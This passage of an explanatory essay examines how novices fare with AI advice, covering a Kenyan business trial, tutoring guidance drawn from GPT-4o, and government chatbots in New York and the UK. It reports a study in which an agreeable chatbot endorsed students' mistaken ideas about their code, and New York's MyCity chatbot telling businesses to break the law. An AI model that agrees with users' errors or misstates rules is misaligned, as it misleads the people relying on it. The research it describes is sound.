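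A mixture of good and bad suggestions can also explain why the assistant had large effects on some businesses but none on average. Suppose half of its suggestions raise profits by 10% and the other half lower them by 10%. Owners who choose at random break even on average, those who choose only good suggestions gain 10%, and those who choose only bad ones lose 10%. Otis and colleagues illustrate this with a similar range of effects, in which discounting prices does harm and a more targeted idea, renting out new gaming accessories, helps. As with the lists of possible illnesses in the Oxford trial, people had the right answer in front of them but needed some expertise to pick it out.

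This explanation is plausible but less certain than the results. Nobody randomly assigned owners to follow generic or tailored advice. In an earlier draft, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) attributed the harm to weaker owners asking about harder problems, but they dropped that explanation from the published paper. Weaker businesses may also have had thinner margins, in which case the same price cut would have hurt them more than it hurt stronger competitors. The researchers surveyed owners about seven possible explanations, including management practices, innovation and time management, and found no effect that remained clear after correcting for the number of comparisons.

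The weaker owners also weren't necessarily novices. Many people in the trial had run a business for a year or less, but just over half had completed college, and a business can do badly because of its location or bad luck. The trial shows that the same advice can help some owners and harm others, but it doesn't directly compare trained people with untrained ones.

By contrast, *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, describes studies in which people with less experience gained more from AI. In one, AI did the most to encourage starting a business among people with no management experience or advanced business education. In others, it improved creative work most for people who were less creative or knew less about the subject. These findings don't necessarily contradict the Kenyan ones, because starting a business or thinking of a new product is closer to outlining an article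 at IG than to keeping a shop profitable. A novice who gets more ideas may still not know which to pursue.

### Chatbots that agree with a novice's mistake

In Kenya, the assistant offered owners several ideas. A chatbot may offer fewer alternatives if the novice starts with a wrong idea and the chatbot agrees with it. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured its effect on 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning.

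Each student tried to fix two short programs that trained machine-learning models to make predictions. The researchers had put four mistakes in each program, such as failing to put measurements on a common scale. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong and then had 10 to 15 minutes to work with a chatbot. They used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a more critical one for the other, but weren't told that the chatbots differed.

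Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received the same notes on what each student seemed to have misunderstood. The researchers instructed only the agreeable one to support the students' ideas. They set the program's score before any repairs as 0% and its score after their own repairs as 100%.

| | Agreeable chatbot | More critical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement to the program | 4.8% | 49.3% |
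| Share of the work spent following unhelpful advice | 47% | 3% |

The students asked the two chatbots about the same number of questions based on mistaken ideas and relied on them about equally, but the chatbots differed in whether they corrected the students. One student asked the agreeable chatbot about a mistaken idea, received code unrelated to the real problem, and spent several turns trying to make it run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

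Seventeen of the 24 students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and on average the students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. Some noticed a difference but blamed their own questions. One thought the agreeable chatbot had offered no alternatives because the question hadn't been open-ended.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of agreeableness. The more critical chatbot was unusually good at correcting students, because its notes came from another model that had access to the solutions. Bo and colleagues also encouraged students to start with their own theories, which gave the agreeable chatbot more mistakes to agree with. In early trials, students who asked an open question such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" got similar replies from both chatbots.

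This suggests that novices could take the simple precaution of asking an open question before offering a theory. "My deck is low enough not to need a railing, right?" contains a conclusion that an agreeable model may accept. "Does my deck need a railing?" leaves out just as many facts but doesn't suggest an answer. The precaution has limits, because a correction doesn't help a novice who rejects it. One student insisted that a model with only six inputs couldn't be overfitting (learning its examples too closely to do well on new ones). When the more critical chatbot said that it was, the student ignored the suggested fix and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

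### Putting teachers' unstated knowledge into words

The technology specialists at IG had a good text but didn't know what made it good. A novice might be able to learn this if specialists could write it down, but much of that knowledge is tacit, so the specialists themselves may be unable to explain it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* by having a model study what experts did instead of asking them to explain it.

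The study used online maths lessons for children in the first to fifth grades. In one lesson, a child was asked how many cookies Mike has left if he starts with four and eats three, and the child answered ten. The novice tutor praised the attempt and moved on. An expert teacher who was asked to respond to the same mistake suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 such exchanges, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and asked it to describe how the experts think. The model produced eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking questions that lead the child to the mistake, and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, they used a three-step framework that other researchers had built from interviews with four expert tutors. In that framework, the tutor identifies the type of error, chooses a strategy and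 decides on its purpose, with up to 11 options at each step.

The participants were American adults who had never tutored maths. The researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of guidance or none, and each group had between 85 and 99 people after exclusions. Participants saw three worked examples and then replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring it was. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts' score for the same mistakes.

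| Guidance | Gap behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 points |
| GPT-4o's advice without seeing any lessons | 0.48 points |
| GPT-4o's advice from the lessons, limited to three steps | 0.46 points |
| GPT-4o's advice from the lessons, with no limit | −0.09 points |

Novices with the last type of guidance scored about the same as the experts, and 0.52 points higher than those who had the experts' own framework. The uncertainty is wide enough that their true performance could be somewhat worse or better than the experts'. But their lead over every other group was larger than chance would easily explain.

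The format of the guidance mattered as much as its source. When GPT-4o had to fit what it had learned into three steps, its guidance worked no better than the experts' framework. A long list of steps didn't help either if GPT-4o hadn't seen the lessons. The experts' framework was closer to a conditional answer, in the sense used for the railing, because novices had to choose from its options, while the eight steps gave direct instructions. This difference may partly explain why the framework did worse.

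Most of the advantage over the experts' framework came from more caring replies, and the usefulness scores didn't differ clearly. One of the eight steps is to start by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of this group's replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the experts' framework, encouraging the child was only one option among many.

It isn't clear that this advice was ever tacit. In a related test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using different sets of guidance. General tips from two university websites, which anyone could have read, led to replies that scored about as well overall as those based on the expert lessons, and one set of tips led to more caring replies. The guidance drawn from the lessons did produce more useful replies than either set of tips, by 0.4 and 0.6 points, so GPT-4o had extracted something specific to teaching maths. But because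 GPT-4o wrote the replies, the test doesn't show that novices could use that knowledge.

The scoring is a smaller concern. A model might favour advice it had written, but the results were similar when another company's model scored the replies. Eight people with tutoring experience also rated a sample. They mostly agreed with GPT-4o about which replies were more caring, but agreed less about which were more useful. Nobody measured whether the children learned more, because the lessons had ended before the novices wrote their replies.

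The researchers also left out exchanges with missing context. They had set aside 280 exchanges for testing, but used only the 122 from which somebody could work out what maths problem the child had been given. In the other 158, a tutor would first have had to find out what the problem was.

The experiment weakens the claim that text can't convey tacit knowledge. Experts may be unable to explain everything they do, but a model can look for patterns in their work and describe some of them in words a novice can follow.

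The stronger version of the claim is that written rules can't supply the judgment needed to apply them. This experiment hardly tests that, because advice like "acknowledge the child's effort" suits almost every mistake. A harder test would be to give novices advice that is right for a child who has guessed but wrong for one who has misunderstood subtraction, and see whether they could tell the two children apart. The usefulness scores are the closest measure of this judgment, and on those the model's guidance had no clear advantage over the experts' framework. Writing replies to children also doesn't require the physical skills that laboratory work does.

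The same method could help with unwritten building rules, such as how a local official treats a deck with a built-in bench. If the building department kept several hundred of that official's written decisions, a model might work out whether the official measures the guard's height from the deck or from the seat, and tell the homeowner in one sentence. Teaching the same homeowner to recognise a rotten post in one sentence would be much harder.

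## Interviews with experts and records of advice services in use

In the maths tutoring study, a model inferred what expert teachers do from their replies to children. In *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe*, a Google Research study, Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis (2025) instead interviewed 26 experts who often get complicated questions from the public. Eleven worked in health care, four were attorneys and four were librarians. The rest included an electrician, a hotel concierge and a receptionist at a veterinary clinic. Each wrote down examples of such questions and then discussed them in a one-hour interview.

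### What experts do with a layperson's question

The experts narrow questions that are too broad. Visitors often ask the concierge for the best restaurant on the Las Vegas Strip. She first asks what type of food they like, which rules out more restaurants than a budget would because there are many in every price range. A travel agent finds that clients don't like to reveal their budget, so she mentions a cheaper destination and a luxury one and sees how they react.

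The experts widened questions that were too narrow. A patient with a high white blood cell count had searched the internet and asked a doctor, "Could I have lymphoma?" The doctor explained the risk factors, none of which the patient had, and the two of them went through the patient's history to find more likely causes. A prisoner asked his attorney whether he would win a new trial. The attorney told him the more important question was whether he was willing to risk a longer sentence, which a new trial could bring.

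Sometimes the experts addressed a different question from the one they were asked. A patient with diabetes asked a nurse, "Will I need insulin forever?" The nurse asked what had prompted the question and learned that the patient was worried about no longer qualifying for a weight-loss drug. They then talked about losing weight.

Clarifying questions cover the first of these moves, because they obtain facts that narrow the answer. They cover only part of the third. The nurse asked a question, but the reply changed what she needed to answer. They don't cover widening, in which the expert tells people something they didn't know to ask about.

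The count of missing facts, k, has the same limit, because counting them presupposes that the user asked the right question. Suppose a toddler keeps squeezing between the posts of a deck railing, and the homeowner asks how high the railing must be. A model could ask about the drop, the building and the location, and then give the correct height, but the homeowner needed to know how wide the gaps can be. Most of the experiments on clarifying questions couldn't detect this failure, because the researchers started with the right question and removed facts from it.

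The experts also gave conditional answers. A family asked a nurse practitioner whether to change a wound dressing every day. He suggested they consider how much fluid was draining and whether changing the dressing hurt. The family could observe both, so they could probably tell which case applied to them more easily than a homeowner could with "unless your jurisdiction has amended the guard height".

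Freeman and colleagues chose people who could describe how they handled such questions, so the interviews show good practice as skilled people remember it. Nobody checked whether the answers were right or helped the people who asked. None of the published examples is about a building.

### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City released a chatbot to help business owners follow its rules. The chatbot was part of a website called MyCity, ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. The Markup, a news organisation, tested it in March 2024. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a repost of that investigation, gives both the chatbot's answers and the actual rules:

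| What the chatbot said | The rule, according to The Markup | Who could legally follow the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords don't have to accept housing vouchers | They do, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives | Landlords covered by the exception |
| Landlords may lock out a tenant | Not if the tenant has lived there for 30 days | At most, landlords with very recent tenants |
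| There is no limit on rent | Rent-stabilized apartments have limits | Landlords of other apartments |
| Restaurants may refuse cash | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it | Nobody |
| Employers may take workers' tips | They may not, but can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage | Nobody |
| Funeral homes may conceal their prices | The Federal Trade Commission forbids this | Nobody |

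The last three answers are false. The first three are right for some landlords, so they are misapplied answers for most of the landlords they would harm. But missing context is a poor explanation for them, because the chatbot served only New York and didn't have to guess the place. A sensible default would also fit the usual case, and the answer about vouchers fitted only the exception. The chatbot probably lacked the rule or failed to use it. Asking again about a large building where the landlord doesn't live would have helped to test this.

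Asking the same question again was not a reliable way to check the chatbot's answer. A reporter once got the answer that landlords did have to accept vouchers, but ten members of staff who asked all got the answer that landlords didn't.

The city then added a warning not to use the replies as legal or professional advice. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot still said people could use it for "professional business advice". The page also told users to check answers through its links, but the chatbot often gave none.

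The city later improved some answers and seemed to limit which questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by February 4.

This record can't show how often the chatbot was wrong, because The Markup chose the questions and reported the failures. A city spokesperson said the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, but that doesn't tell us the error rate either.

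### The UK government's chatbot

The British government's GOV.UK Chat uses one of Anthropic's Claude models to answer questions using official guidance. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, based on assessments by experts and automated tools.

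An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance, so the remaining 10% weren't all false. Many had answered only part of the question. But the chatbot answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer.

The chatbot's developers had taught it to ask a clarifying question when a request was ambiguous, because some people in the first pilot had worded their questions in ways that got no answer. They didn't publish the earlier answer rate to compare with the 88%, so it's unknown how much the clarifying questions helped.

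User satisfaction hardly changed as accuracy improved. *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that just under 65% of users were satisfied in a late 2023 test, although the answers weren't accurate enough for a government site. In the app pilot, 64% were satisfied, but that figure seems to come from only 45 survey responses, and slow replies may have lowered it.

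An assessor who reads a question and its answer usually can't see the asker's circumstances, so they could rate an answer as accurate even though it is wrong for the asker. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides, found a likely example when it tested the GOV.UK chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes someone with a pension of £33,000 who asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating.

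The chatbot began its reply with "No", which is correct if the pension is the person's only income. But the limit is £35,000 of total taxable income, so someone who also received £3,000 in taxable rent would be over it. The chatbot could have found this out by asking, "Do you have any other income?" The reply later suggested checking the threshold, but LITRG worries that people will stop reading after the first line.

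Another answer got the rule itself wrong. The chatbot said that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax, but tax law generally treats the gift as a sale at market value. The answer could still be right by luck, for example if the house had not risen in value. The chatbot did well on a question about bank interest. LITRG found it less accurate on tax than the official figure of 90%, but tested far fewer questions. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that the chatbot also can't use the tax authority's detailed manuals.

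People also get conflicting advice about how much to tell the chatbot. LITRG recommends giving as much information as possible. But the app tells people not to share personal information, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), and it rejects questions that contain phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers. That filter wouldn't block someone's income or age, but a cautious person might leave them out.

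The service also "does not attempt to provide advice". *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains that the service's software separates requests for advice from questions that guidance can answer. But "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" would sound like advice to the pensioner.

### Assistants that remember the project

Some services for professionals store the facts that determine an answer so that users don't have to repeat them. UpCodes, an American company with a searchable library of building codes, says its assistant remembers the jurisdiction, the building's type and size, the code year and other project details between sessions. Users can also upload documents, such as a building official's comments on their plans.

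For the simplified railing question, storing the place and building type would lower k from 3 to 1, leaving only the drop. The official's comments could also supply a fact that the porch owner couldn't have known, such as how the official interprets an exception.

Storing facts also creates a new way to misapply a rule. A contractor who starts a second job in another county without changing the settings will get answers for the first county. The stored code year can also become outdated, as it would have for an Oklahoma project when the state changed editions in September 2026. An architect would probably notice the wrong edition in a citation, but few homeowners would.

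### Who checks the work and who answers for it

Professional bodies have told their members that using AI doesn't reduce their responsibility. The Institution of Structural Engineers advises treating a language model like an inexperienced junior engineer. Its guidance *Calculation models*, which includes text from June 2025, makes whoever uses the model responsible for the result. Once an engineer issues the work for review, a competent human engineer must check it and accept responsibility for its correctness.

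The guidance also recommends that engineers tell the model the structure's country, type and material and, if it is historic, its age and the reason for altering it. This is nearly a list of the facts that decide the answer, and a homeowner could supply most of them if asked.

When a check must be independent, the checker shouldn't use the same underlying model as the designer, because both could miss the same errors. Novices who ask a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer face the same problem, since chatbots with different brand names may run on the same model.

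The Royal Architectural Institute of Canada similarly states that AI doesn't replace an architect's duty of care. Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reports that the US licensing boards hold architects accountable for everything they submit under their seal. No building authority appears to have published a comparable statement about applications that owners prepare with AI.

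These rules protect the public only when a licensed person is involved, and whether one is required depends on the place and the project. Hartford, Connecticut, doesn't require a designer's stamp on drawings for a new home of up to 5,000 square feet, according to the city's *Review Permit Requirements by Building Type*. In Santa Clarita, California, a licensed architect or engineer must prepare the plans for most types of project, according to the city's *Building & Safety* page.

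If a homeowner doesn't hire a designer, the permit reviewer may be the first trained person to see the plans. A reviewer in Sacramento should catch a 36-inch guard if the drawings show its height, but reviewers don't do a designer's job. West Northamptonshire Council's *Before you apply for building control* tells English homeowners that its officers can't provide design advice or guide them through a project's details. The UK government's *Building regulations approval* page tells owners to contact a building control body if they can't decide whether they need approval, but an owner whom a chatbot has already told that they don't need it has little reason to call.

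Mistakes that nobody catches can cause problems for the owner later. In Wales, the local authority won't issue a completion certificate for work that it considers in breach of the regulations, and the breach may come to light when the owner sells, according to Planning Portal's *Failure to comply with the building regulations*. LITRG reminds users of the government chatbot that taxpayers are responsible for following tax law. It is less clear whether a software company might share the liability when its tool wrongly reports that a design complies with UK regulations, a question Fagan and Watts (2025) raise in *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Architect*.

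The public chatbots also leave the checking to their users. The human review entry in the official record for GOV.UK Chat, Government Digital Service's *DSIT* (2025), states that the service shows users which pages an answer came from and encourages them to verify it. This works for the pensioner who follows the link and reads about total income, but less well for someone who can't tell which condition on the page applies to them.

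### Errors and successes that nobody records

Design errors often come to light because somebody happens to suspect a problem. British engineers can report safety problems to a voluntary scheme called CROSS. In one case, which didn't involve a language model, an unqualified designer relied on a computer program to design retaining walls 1.2 metres high. The program produced more than 40 pages of output, but the walls could have overturned. Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1210 & 1228* explains that the error was found because a surveyor asked a chartered engineer to check the design.

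Building Engineer's *CROSSUK* describes another case, in which a builder stopped work on removing a load-bearing wall because the design looked wrong. A less experienced builder might have carried on. Neither case would have been reported to CROSS if nobody had questioned the design. CROSS has published more than 1,000 reports in over twenty years, according to the Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS*, but this count doesn't measure how common such errors are.

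Records of people using chatbots at work are even rarer. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests for chatbot transcripts about writing laws to over 120 American local governments. Some refused and a handful sent screenshots. Only the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, provided a full history of 1,974 sessions.

Downing (2026) reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* that the city manager of Kingsland found data center rules proposed for another Georgia county and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them for his city. The city council passed the result 3–0, and one member praised the work. But the ordinance used a zoning district that the city reportedly doesn't have, and the city's water superintendent didn't recognise one of its fees and called another a mistake. The manager had named the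 city in his request, but ChatGPT would also have needed the city's zoning districts and fees.

The council later rescinded the ordinance. Downing also mentions a skipped public hearing, so the drafting errors may not have been the reason. Without the transcripts, few people would have known ChatGPT was involved.

Successes are even less likely to leave a record. If a homeowner in Sacramento gets the right height from a chatbot, builds a 42-inch guard and passes inspection, nobody has a reason to write about it. The British government keeps its chatbot's questions and answers for 12 months, but those logs don't record what people did next. Reported failures therefore can't show whether novices do better or worse with a chatbot than without one.

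A building department could learn more by asking every permit applicant whether they had used a chatbot, and comparing how often the plans of users and non-users failed review. It would have to compare similar projects, because people who use chatbots may do so because they can't afford an architect. The survey would also miss owners who never applied because a chatbot had told them, rightly or wrongly, that they didn't need a permit.
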